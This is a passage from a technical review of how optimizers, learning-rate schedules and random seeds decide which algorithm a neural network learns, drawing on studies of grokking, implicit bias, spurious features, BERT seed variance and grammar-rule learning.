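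The equation also doesn't easily explain why networks that grok modular addition memorize first. With enough training data, a preference for simple solutions should favour the generalizing algorithm from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off doesn't cover decreases in complexity, except through smaller terms they left out.

The two explanations may describe different stages of training. Wurgaft and colleagues start their equation after the earliest part of training, and its main success is describing the later shift from generalizing to memorizing. Slowing the induction head changed which circuit formed early. To test whether the explanations divide this way, one could fit the constants on ordinary runs, then slow only the generalizing circuit while keeping the constants fixed. If speed matters only early, the first boundary should move while the long-run outcome stays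 the same.

Another test would train two groups of networks under identical conditions, one starting from a memorizing solution and the other from a generalizing one. If only loss and complexity matter, both groups should end up with the same algorithm. Varma and colleagues' experiments on modular addition suggest that they might not, at least within practical training times. Networks that had already generalized kept doing so on amounts of data too small for networks trained from scratch to generalize.

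### Candidates chosen in advance

Wurgaft and colleagues had to supply the two predictors, and they derived the generalizing one from the true distribution of tasks. The equation therefore ranks only algorithms that someone has already identified. In their three tasks, other simple candidates, such as always predicting the average, soon fell behind. On Markov chains there are four candidates, and Wurgaft and colleagues expect extending the equation to them to be straightforward, but they haven't done it.

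The candidates are also functions, not algorithms, so a network that used a third procedure could still fit well if its outputs lay between those of the two predictors. Two procedures with the same outputs have the same loss, so only their complexity could separate them. The prediction for the Clock and the Pizza therefore depends entirely on file size, a complexity measure that ignores the architecture. File size is the same at every attention rate, so it can't explain why changing the attention rate changes the algorithm. A measure that depends on the architecture, such as the local learning coefficient, could in principle explain this.

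## Optimizers and learning-rate schedules

Changing the optimizer can change where training ends, even though it does not change the loss or file size of any candidate algorithm. Each optimizer has its own implicit bias towards some of the weight settings that fit the training data. Claims about this bias can concern a network's weights, its function or its algorithm. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, and networks whose functions differ on inputs outside the training data can still use the same algorithm with different numbers.

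### Three optimizers on one problem

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes the gradient on a random batch of examples and steps against it. It often uses *momentum*, which means that it follows a running average m of recent gradients. *Adam* also keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient, and moves each weight by

−η · m/√v.

Adam divides m, a bias-corrected running average of the gradient, by √v, where v is the same kind of average of the squared gradient. A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. At the first step m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so theorists often replace Adam with *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient update.

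*Muon*, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the running average of the gradient, sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the weights. Setting the singular values to 1 is called *orthogonalization*, and Muon approximates it with a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes little computation.

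The three optimizers reach different solutions even on a problem with one training example. Suppose a model has four weights in a 2 × 2 table and outputs the sum of its inputs times its weights. The inputs are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the target is 10, so any weights with

2w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₂₁ + 2w₂₂ = 10

fit exactly. All weights start at zero, and the gradient is always a multiple of the input table [2, 1; 1, 2]. SGD moves along that table until it fits. Adam moves all four weights equally, and reaches the target when each is 10/6. Muon splits the table into the patterns [½, ½; ½, ½] with strength 3 and [½, −½; −½, ½] with strength 1. With both strengths set to 1, the patterns add up to [1, 0; 0, 1], so Muon changes only the two diagonal weights.

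| Optimizer | Final weights | Root of the sum of squares | Largest weight | Largest singular value | Output for inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 3.16 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Adam | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Muon | 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each optimizer finds the exact solution that is smallest by its own measure of size. These solutions give different outputs on the new input, so the optimizers have produced different functions. All three models still use the same algorithm, a weighted sum.

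### Which margin each optimizer maximizes

Without weight decay, a network that already fits its training data keeps lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, so only the direction of the weights can settle. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove where that direction can end up. Gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon each tend to maximize the *margin*, the smallest lead that the right answer has on any training example after the weights are rescaled to size 1. Size means the square root of the sum of squared weights for gradient descent with momentum, the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam, and the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon.

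Gronich and Vardi's theorem covers two-class problems and homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a power of c. It requires smooth activations, continuous-time training with a decaying learning rate, and Adam without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. They assume that the direction of the weights converges, with a positive margin. They prove that the limit meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, so its margin need not be the largest available.

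In experiments, two-layer networks learned to sort 2,048 handwritten digits into even and odd. SGD-like, Adam-like and Muon training each reached the largest margin by its own measure. This also held for networks with ReLU, which the theorem covers only under an extra condition. The experiments show that the networks' weights differ, but not how much the networks disagree on new images.

With weight decay, the weights can no longer grow forever. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that AdamW moves towards points that meet the first-order conditions for the lowest loss under a limit on the largest weight. Varma and colleagues instead compared memorizing and generalizing circuits by the root of the sum of squared weights. One weight of 3 and nine weights of 1 are equal by that measure, but the largest weight is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Which circuit is more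 efficient may therefore depend on the optimizer.

### One feature at a time or all at once

Optimizers also affect the order in which a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon that has no momentum and orthogonalizes exactly. They first consider a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights, which has to learn several patterns of different strengths s. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, and the time for each is proportional to 1/s. Under the simplified Muon, all patterns grow together, and the learned strength at time t is

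min(t², s).

If the target has two patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker pattern as the stronger one. Muon finishes learning the weaker pattern at time 1 and the stronger one at time 2. Both optimizers eventually learn the full target, so the functions they learn differ only if training stops early.

The same contrast appears for in-context regression with one layer of linear attention, the type of model that Lu and colleagues solved. Gradient descent learns one attention head at a time, while the simplified Muon learns all of them at once. Under the theorem's assumptions, the heads' combined weights end up identical for both optimizers. In simulations with 20 heads and a two-dimensional task, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task needed, while Muon spread the same function over all of them, so the individual heads'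 weights differed.

The order of learning can change which function a network learns when the training data allow a shortcut. In one experiment, seven input sources and seven output sources share a linear hidden layer. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed output vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output source. The networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD also got the other 35 combinations right.

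The hidden layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, which matches the dimension of the task, while the one trained with Muon had a much higher rank. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each solution grows. A hidden unit that serves many combinations receives gradient from all of them, so the shared solution grows faster under SGD. Muon's orthogonalization removes that advantage. Rank is a rough diagnostic here, but the experiment comes close to showing that the optimizers learn different algorithms, with SGD learning one mapping for all sources and Muon storing separate mappings.

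### What this costs a small transformer

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers, with two attention heads per layer and no MLPs, to continue sequences that count round a cycle of eight numbers. Each sequence has a fixed skip, so a skip of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. They trained the transformers on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested them on a skip of −2. The transformer trained with SGD learned the unseen skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. Adam and AdamW also failed. SGD's solution relied mostly on one head, and Muon's used both heads about equally.

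The result persisted with a different held-out skip and with three or four heads, but not with several more realistic changes. SGD also failed on the unseen skip when cross-entropy loss replaced squared error, when layer normalization (which rescales activity inside the network) was added, or when MLP layers were added. It struggled when the heads had rank 8 or 4 instead of 12. The experiment shows that the optimizer can determine whether a transformer generalizes, but not that SGD would do better in practice, because most language models have cross-entropy loss, normalization and MLPs.

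The experiment shows that the networks compute different functions, and their weights suggest that they use different algorithms. Dragutinović and colleagues infer that the network trained with SGD learned the cyclic structure. But every sequence repeats after at most eight symbols, so an induction head could also predict most of an unseen sequence by copying. Breaking the repetition partway through a sequence would show whether the network uses the cyclic structure or copies earlier symbols.

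### Simple features and spurious ones

A *spurious* feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the background in photographs of birds. Whether SGD's preference for simple solutions helps depends on which is easier to learn, the spurious feature or one that also predicts the label elsewhere.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a case where it hurts. One class forms two clusters of points, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the other class forms one cluster around (−0.375, 0). They prove that gradient descent turns every neuron of a two-layer ReLU network to the horizontal direction, so the network looks only at whether x₁ is positive. Sign descent, which stands in for Adam, gives neurons in three directions, and in a wide network the prediction is the sign of

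3x₁ + |x₂|.

The point (−0.05, 0.3) is closer to a cluster of the first class, but the predictor learned by gradient descent assigns it to the second because x₁ is negative. The other formula gives 0.15, which assigns the point correctly. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the predictor that uses this other formula makes fewer errors under certain conditions on the clusters. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but experiments without these assumptions gave similar results. Adam also did better than SGD on image and text benchmarks with spurious correlations, including on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy.

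Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon and also beat Adam. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better than SGD. This fits the theory that SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel.

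Simple classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could also read out both features from both networks, so the optimizers had changed how much each feature counted in the answer. In both this experiment and the one with clusters, the networks learned different functions. SGD's simplicity bias doesn't by itself make it better or worse at avoiding spurious features.

### Equal error and different predictions

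Networks trained on noisy data can make different predictions even when their test errors are nearly the same. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to predict the next-day volatility of US stocks, using 13 seeds for each of the 12 combinations. On 564,795 test observations, errors differed significantly in only 7 of the 66 pairwise comparisons.

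Cortesi and colleagues gave the optimizers the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions of two optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimizer. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer. Predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, but the size of the error differed by less than 0.7 percent.

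LSTMs trained with Muon put more weight on days in the middle of the input window, while those trained with Adam put more weight on recent days. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns, but their turnover differed by up to 58 percent. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, so the study compares whole training recipes rather than optimizers alone. It shows that the models learned different functions but doesn't classify their algorithms. A linear model with hand-built averages over several periods had the lowest error of all, which suggests that these data constrain the function only weakly.

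### Optimizers on modular addition

Algorithms are easier to diagnose in modular addition, since a trained network's frequencies give some information about its algorithm. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 40 percent of the sums modulo 97. Networks trained with Muon's full orthogonalization but without its extra scaling factor reached 95 percent test accuracy after 1,744 steps on average, compared with 2,372 for AdamW. Networks trained with only the scaling were no faster than AdamW.

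The embeddings also differed in their inverse participation ratio, which is high when a few frequencies dominate. It was 0.085 for AdamW and 0.022 for Muon. If the measure covers the 48 available frequencies, an even spread gives 1/48, or 0.021. AdamW thus led to the familiar solution with a few dominant frequencies, while the Muon run's embedding used all frequencies almost equally. Wang used AdamW for the embeddings in both cases, so the difference must come from how Muon trained the other matrices.

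This could be a change of algorithm similar to the one McCracken and colleagues found between networks that use a few frequencies and networks that use all of them. But random embeddings are also spread evenly over the frequencies. Wang tries to rule out that Muon left the embeddings unchanged by showing that, under every optimizer, the change in the embedding was about as large as the initial embedding, with ratios between 0.994 and 0.998. However, an embedding that shrank almost to nothing and kept its random pattern would give the same ratio. Wang calls the frequency measure a coarse proxy. Deleting frequencies from the trained network one at a time and checking its accuracy would show how many it uses, and the 2023 diagnostics could then distinguish Clock from Pizza.

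Orthogonalized steps may also affect how long learning continues. SGD slows down as the gradient shrinks, while Muon's steps keep a fixed length. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to add a and b modulo 31, using Muon-like steps for the hidden weights. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 networks kept perfect training accuracy and their training loss varied by less than 8 percent, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum a+b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, so the features changed while the loss stayed nearly flat.

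When circuits compete during training, a circuit that falls behind receives little gradient. Adam and Muon both enlarge small gradients, so an early lead might protect the leading circuit less under these optimizers than under SGD. Repeating the Markov-chain experiments with each optimizer would test this.

### When a schedule changes more than the speed

A *learning-rate schedule* changes the learning rate η during training. *Warm-up* raises it from near zero over the first steps, step decay cuts it by a fixed factor at intervals, and *cosine annealing* lowers it along a cosine curve. Most studies of schedules are about how fast the loss falls. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025), for instance, reports that warm-up allows larger stable learning rates. Attia and Koren (2025), in *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic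 Optimization*, prove that annealing reduces the harm from a badly chosen learning rate in convex problems. With linear decay, a rate that is off by a factor of 27 worsens the error bound by a factor of 3, compared with 27 for a fixed rate.

There is a reason to expect schedules to affect only speed. With infinitely small steps and no momentum, the weights follow

dθ/dt = −η(t) · (g + λθ),

with g the gradient and λ the weight decay. Doubling η makes the weights travel the same path twice as fast. A schedule can then change the result only by changing how far along the path the network is when training stops. For a network that passes through several algorithms, that is enough to change the one it ends with.

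Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, separate the two effects by comparing networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. They varied the learning rate and the exponent p in the update

−η · m/(v + ε)ᵖ,

where ε is a small constant. This update is SGD with momentum at p = 0 and close to Adam at p = ½. Once the training losses matched, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, but the effect of p on how updates were divided among the weights remained. On a standard image task, changing p also changed which images the network found hardest, which is a difference in function. The diagnostics for the learning rate mostly track updates during training, so they can't exclude a lasting effect on the algorithm.

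Because gradient descent takes steps of finite size, the learning rate η limits which minima a network can settle at. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) notes that the distance shrinks only if ηh is between 0 and 2. At η = 0.1, a network can settle at a minimum with curvature 5 but not at one with curvature 50. Lowering η to 0.03 makes both minima stable, but a network that has already settled at the flatter one will probably stay there. However, rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change the curvature without changing the function, so a large learning rate may exclude some of the weight settings that implement an algorithm without excluding the algorithm itself.

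Learning rates also affect whether a solution lasts. When Wang cut Muon's approximation to a single round of Newton–Schulz iteration, networks reached 95 percent test accuracy soonest, after 1,395 steps on average. At a learning rate of 0.001, six of eight seeds then collapsed, with accuracy falling as low as 23 to 38 percent. The same variant was stable at 0.0003, while at 0.003 solutions were difficult to maintain with every optimizer.

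Using different learning rates for different weights can change the training path even when steps are infinitely small. Gronich and Vardi's theorem gives an example for networks whose matrices are trained with Muon and whose other weights are trained with Adam. The weight size used in the margin is the larger of two numbers, the largest weight trained with Adam and the largest singular value of the matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Doubling Adam's rate doubles the second number, so the ratio of the two rates helps determine which solution training favours.

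AdamW had failed on the unseen skip in the cycle task. In the clearest experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues started training the weights in stages, one head after another and row by row within each head, in effect keeping each weight's learning rate at zero until its turn. With this schedule, AdamW's network did much better on the unseen skip. Presenting the training skips in stages had not helped Muon. The success of the staged weights varied a lot with the learning rate, but the result supports the idea that SGD generalizes on this task because it learns one part at a time. Timing alone changed the function the network learned, since the optimizer, data and architecture stayed the same.

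Switching optimizers partway through training is another kind of schedule. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that on handwritten digits, switching from Muon to Adam after 40 steps gave a lower training loss than using Adam alone. Loss and accuracy don't show whether the networks learned different algorithms.

### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

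Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose and design optimizers for the solutions they produce. They say the field judges optimizers by speed because speed is all an optimizer affects in a convex problem with a single minimum. A neural network has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on the path the optimizer takes. The architecture limits which functions a network can represent, but the optimizer also limits which of them training can reach, so what an architecture can express only partly determines the result.

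Their first example concerns forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of digits, one pair after another, using either Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, or Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The networks trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. In a similar experiment with three scrambled versions of the digits, Shampoo's networks forgot less and their hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD makes wasteful movements, which spread the activity over more dimensions and interfere with earlier tasks.

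The other example is an optimizer that favours *sparse* networks, in which most weights are near zero. It multiplies the gradient of each weight θ by |θ|^β, where β is positive. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. Pascanu and colleagues derive this rule from an existing method that replaces each weight with a power of another number. The method trains less smoothly, but it lets researchers remove many weights with little loss of accuracy.

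Pascanu and colleagues consider two objections to choosing optimizers for the solutions they favor. The first is that the derivation of the sparse optimizer shows that rewriting the model can have the same effect as changing the optimizer, so it might be simpler to keep one optimizer and search only over models. They accept the equivalence but reply that some preferences are easier to build into an optimizer, and that the architecture of a large pretrained model is hard to redesign. The second objection is that networks should learn useful structure from data instead of having it built in by hand. They reply that every training procedure has some bias, so it is better to choose it deliberately.

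The same kind of optimizer can have opposite effects on different tasks. Gronich and Vardi note that Shampoo, without its memory of past gradients, takes the same orthogonalized steps as the simplified Muon. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo made hidden activity more compact than SGD did, while Dragutinović and colleagues found that the simplified Muon produced a hidden layer of higher rank than SGD did. The two experiments differ in the optimizer's memory, the task and the measure of rank, any of which could explain the opposite results. Training the same networks with all three optimizers on both the task with seven sources and the scrambled digits would show whether the difference lies in the optimizers or in the tasks.

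## What training conditions fix and what the random seed decides

Comparing optimizers, or any other training conditions, takes repeated runs, because two networks that differ only in the seed can learn different algorithms. The claim that a condition selects an algorithm can therefore mean three things:

- *Fixed outcome*: every run under these conditions learns the same algorithm. A single exception refutes the claim.
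- *Fixed odds*: each algorithm appears in a stable share of runs. A new batch of runs with clearly different shares refutes the claim.
- *Fixed family*: every run learns some member of a set of related algorithms, and the seed determines which. A run outside the set refutes the claim.

The 64 Markov-chain networks that split into two groups at the first boundary suggest that training conditions can fix the odds of each outcome. The networks that learned a mathematical group's rule with different irreps suggest that training conditions can fix a family of algorithms, with the seed determining which one a network learns. Modular addition allows too many sets of frequencies for any experiment to estimate the odds of each by counting.

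### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose a network learns the Clock algorithm in 90 percent of runs under one condition and in 60 percent under another. A researcher trains several seeds under one of these conditions, without knowing which, and guesses that it is the 90 percent condition if at least 80 percent of the runs learn the Clock.

| Seeds | Clocks needed to guess 90% | Chance of taking 90% for 60% | Chance of taking 60% for 90% |
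|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% |

Five seeds are too few, and 20 are about enough. Comparing two cells of a phase diagram is harder because the researcher knows neither share in advance. If 9 of 10 runs learn the Clock in one cell and 6 of 10 do in the other, a gap at least that large would arise about 30 percent of the time even if the conditions made no difference. If the true shares are 90 and 60 percent, roughly 32 seeds per cell give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level.

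Showing that training conditions fix an outcome also takes many seeds. If five out of five seeds give the same result, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 out of 50, the upper limit is 6 percent.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration of seed dependence in language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained model from Google, on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

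On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer on an average of 93 percent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test called HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with this swap, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a mean of 19 percent.

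The same networks gave consistent results on other pairs. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", and the second had the student stopping the doctor, no copy got more than 4 percent right. The training conditions nearly determined the outcome for passives, but not for swapped subjects and objects. For the swapped pairs, it is hard to say how likely a copy is to learn the shortcut or the correct rule, because a score of 19 percent fits neither.

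McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to the network, so small differences at the start determine which one it reaches. They propose stronger built-in preferences or more varied training data as remedies.

### Basins in the loss

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation on the same 100 networks. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the loss at αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α between 0 and 1. If the loss rises along this line, a barrier separates the networks.

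There was little or no barrier between two networks that both did well on the word-overlap pairs, or between two that both did badly. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose between a network that did well and one that did badly. Juneja and colleagues grouped all the networks by the barriers between them and found two regions, or basins. Networks in the larger basin used sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Similar basins appeared in a paraphrase-recognition task.

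More training did not reliably move a network to the other basin. In the paraphrase task, networks near the border of the smaller basin tended to drift to the larger one, but those near the middle of either basin settled further into it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model favours a small set of basins, so the family of basins is fixed. They also suggest that a network's position early in training could predict its final strategy.

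The two basins do not sort the networks perfectly, since networks in the better basin that lay close to the border behaved somewhat like those in the other. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the original result when it describes splitting the 100 networks by basin or by diagnostic score as essentially equivalent. The basins also differed in ordinary test accuracy, so they may not reflect the use of syntax alone.

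Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked what such barriers mean in general. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They trained some image classifiers on photographs with a small box whose position revealed the label, and others on the same photographs without it. Moving the box lowered accuracy only for the networks trained with it.

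A straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a region of high loss, even after the researchers matched up the neurons, but they easily found a curved path with low loss. They conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them after accounting for symmetries such as the order of neurons. They do not claim the converse. Two networks joined by a straight low-loss path can still rely on different features, particularly if the features are similarly complex.

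This limits what connected regions can show about algorithms. Tian and colleagues found the path between two modular-addition networks by searching for it, and searched paths can join networks with different mechanisms. The definition of similarity is also based on which input features a network uses. A Clock and a Pizza that both answer every sum correctly respond the same way to any change in the inputs, so this definition would not distinguish them.

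### Two rules for forming a question

A long-running experiment on grammar shows how the effect of a condition that nobody has varied can look like inconsistency between networks. To turn "the dog that can't swim can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb in the main clause and gets "can the dog that can't swim run?" This is the *hierarchical rule*. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb and gets "can't the dog that swim can run?" Researchers train networks only on questions for which both rules give the same answer, then test them on questions for which the rules give different answers. A network that uses the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent, and one that uses the linear rule scores 0.

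Earlier studies disagreed about which rule transformers learn. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to the training objective. Studies that found the linear rule had trained networks to produce the question from the statement, with a loss on the question only. A study that found the hierarchical rule had trained networks to predict every word of both sentences, as language models do. The paper compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, and only predicting every word led to high scores on all five.

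The seed still mattered under the best objective. The average over five seeds was about 75 percent in two of the tasks, though some seeds reached 100 percent. In a deeper network trained with a loss on the question only, three of five seeds learned the hierarchical rule perfectly. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, so it shows little more than that the network can learn the rule.

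Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside a single network. They took a network partway through training that scored 30 percent on the test and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. The remaining part of the network scored 100 percent with one set of heads switched off and 0 with another. Both parts remained detectable for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the part with the linear rule.

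### The mix of sentences

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, explained more of the variation by changing the training sentences. The networks in this experiment are trained to copy statements as well as form questions, and the statements can contain structures that the questions cannot. The important one is *center embedding*, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". A network that predicts each word from its neighbours does badly on such sentences, because the noun nearest to the verb ("cabinet") is not its subject ("keys").

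Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on each mix of statements. Without center-embedded statements, none of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements to copy were center-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Replacing as little as 1 percent of these statements with simpler ones, in which the extra clause comes at the end, sharply lowered the typical score. When 99 percent were simple, networks consistently learned the linear rule.

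Between these extremes, the seed determined the result. With 10 percent simple statements, runs that settled ended with scores near 100 or 0 percent. Other runs never settled, and their scores kept swinging while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change from one test to the next. Unsettled runs were most common when the mix was balanced.

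The number of different sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, networks memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to sentences like those they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The mix of sentences therefore determines which rule a network learns when the mix is extreme, and at most the probability of each rule when it is not. The standard training data for this task contain both types of statement, which probably explains some of the variation that Ahuja and colleagues saw between seeds, but not all of it, because networks trained on the same mix still learned opposite rules. Qin and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data together, so their runs can't be used to tell which of the two determined the rule.

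### Seeds in larger models

Retraining a large model is expensive, so studies of seeds in larger models usually repeat only part of the training or use models far smaller than current commercial ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The smallest networks all failed. From two attention heads per layer or three layers upwards, the runs formed two clusters, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network per size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seed. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so they do not result just from scoring answers as right or wrong. *Transformers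 Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a similar competition between algorithms in sorting.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with 0.5 billion weights in 80 different ways, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 percent, the models split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all of them scored at about the level of random guessing or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights did so consistently at 10 percent. A larger share of exam questions or a larger model therefore raised the odds of reaching that level, eventually to near certainty. The models mostly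 learned the answer format, so these results are limited evidence about capabilities in general.

The seed can also determine when a skill appears, so when training has a fixed length, some seeds may learn the skill before it ends and others may not. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of language models with public checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models did not learn this within 143,000 steps, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

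The skill appeared abruptly, together with attention patterns suited to copying. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred these patterns into the checkpoint just before the change, the earlier model could largely do the task. They infer that finding the right attention pattern is the bottleneck. If so, some seeds that failed might have succeeded with more training, and the odds of success at a given size hold only for a given number of training steps.

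Other work finds more agreement between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia suite and reports highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities converged early, then diverged, and later slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones.

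Larger models do not always vary less between runs, however. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase task, the error of the large version of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, compared with 0.80 for the base version.

Two studies checked their results with three seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training on artificial data first. It used mostly single runs, but repeated one configuration with 3 billion weights using three seeds, with and without the artificial data. Most effects kept their sign across the three seeds, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) scored models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. The typical gap between the best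 and worst seed was small, but the gap was larger for some phenomena with low accuracy. Three seeds give only a rough idea of how often an algorithm appears. If it appears in 60 percent of runs, three runs would still all agree 28 percent of the time.

Models that behave alike may also have different circuits. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) cautions against treating the circuits of one trained model as definitive without checking other initializations. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared the internal development of four small language models. Their large-scale structure was strikingly similar, but one feature related to spacing went through different stages in different seeds. This is more consistent with training conditions fixing a family of possible outcomes than a single outcome.

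### Seeds as conditions nobody has measured

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so in that sense an algorithm that depends on the seed depends on training conditions. In practice, it matters whether we can predict, without training the network, which algorithm it will learn from some property of those weights or that order.

In some cases, the starting weights can be used to predict what a network will learn, such as which irrep a neuron will represent. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also studies the effect of initialization, using several thousand seeds to map which of three competing induction circuits a three-layer transformer learns. In other cases, the result depended on training conditions that hadn't been accounted for, such as the objective and the mix of sentences in the grammar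 experiments.

In the remaining cases, the seed has still affected the outcome under every control tried so far. Nobody has shown how to predict from the starting weights which basin a copy of BERT will reach, or which rule a network will learn from a mixed set of sentences. Such a predictor may exist, but until someone finds it, we can say at most that the training conditions fix the odds of each algorithm or the family it comes from. A simple next experiment would be to train networks with every combination of several sets of starting weights and several data orders. If the starting weights determine the algorithm regardless of data order, the search for a predictor can focus on them.

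### What a phase diagram should report

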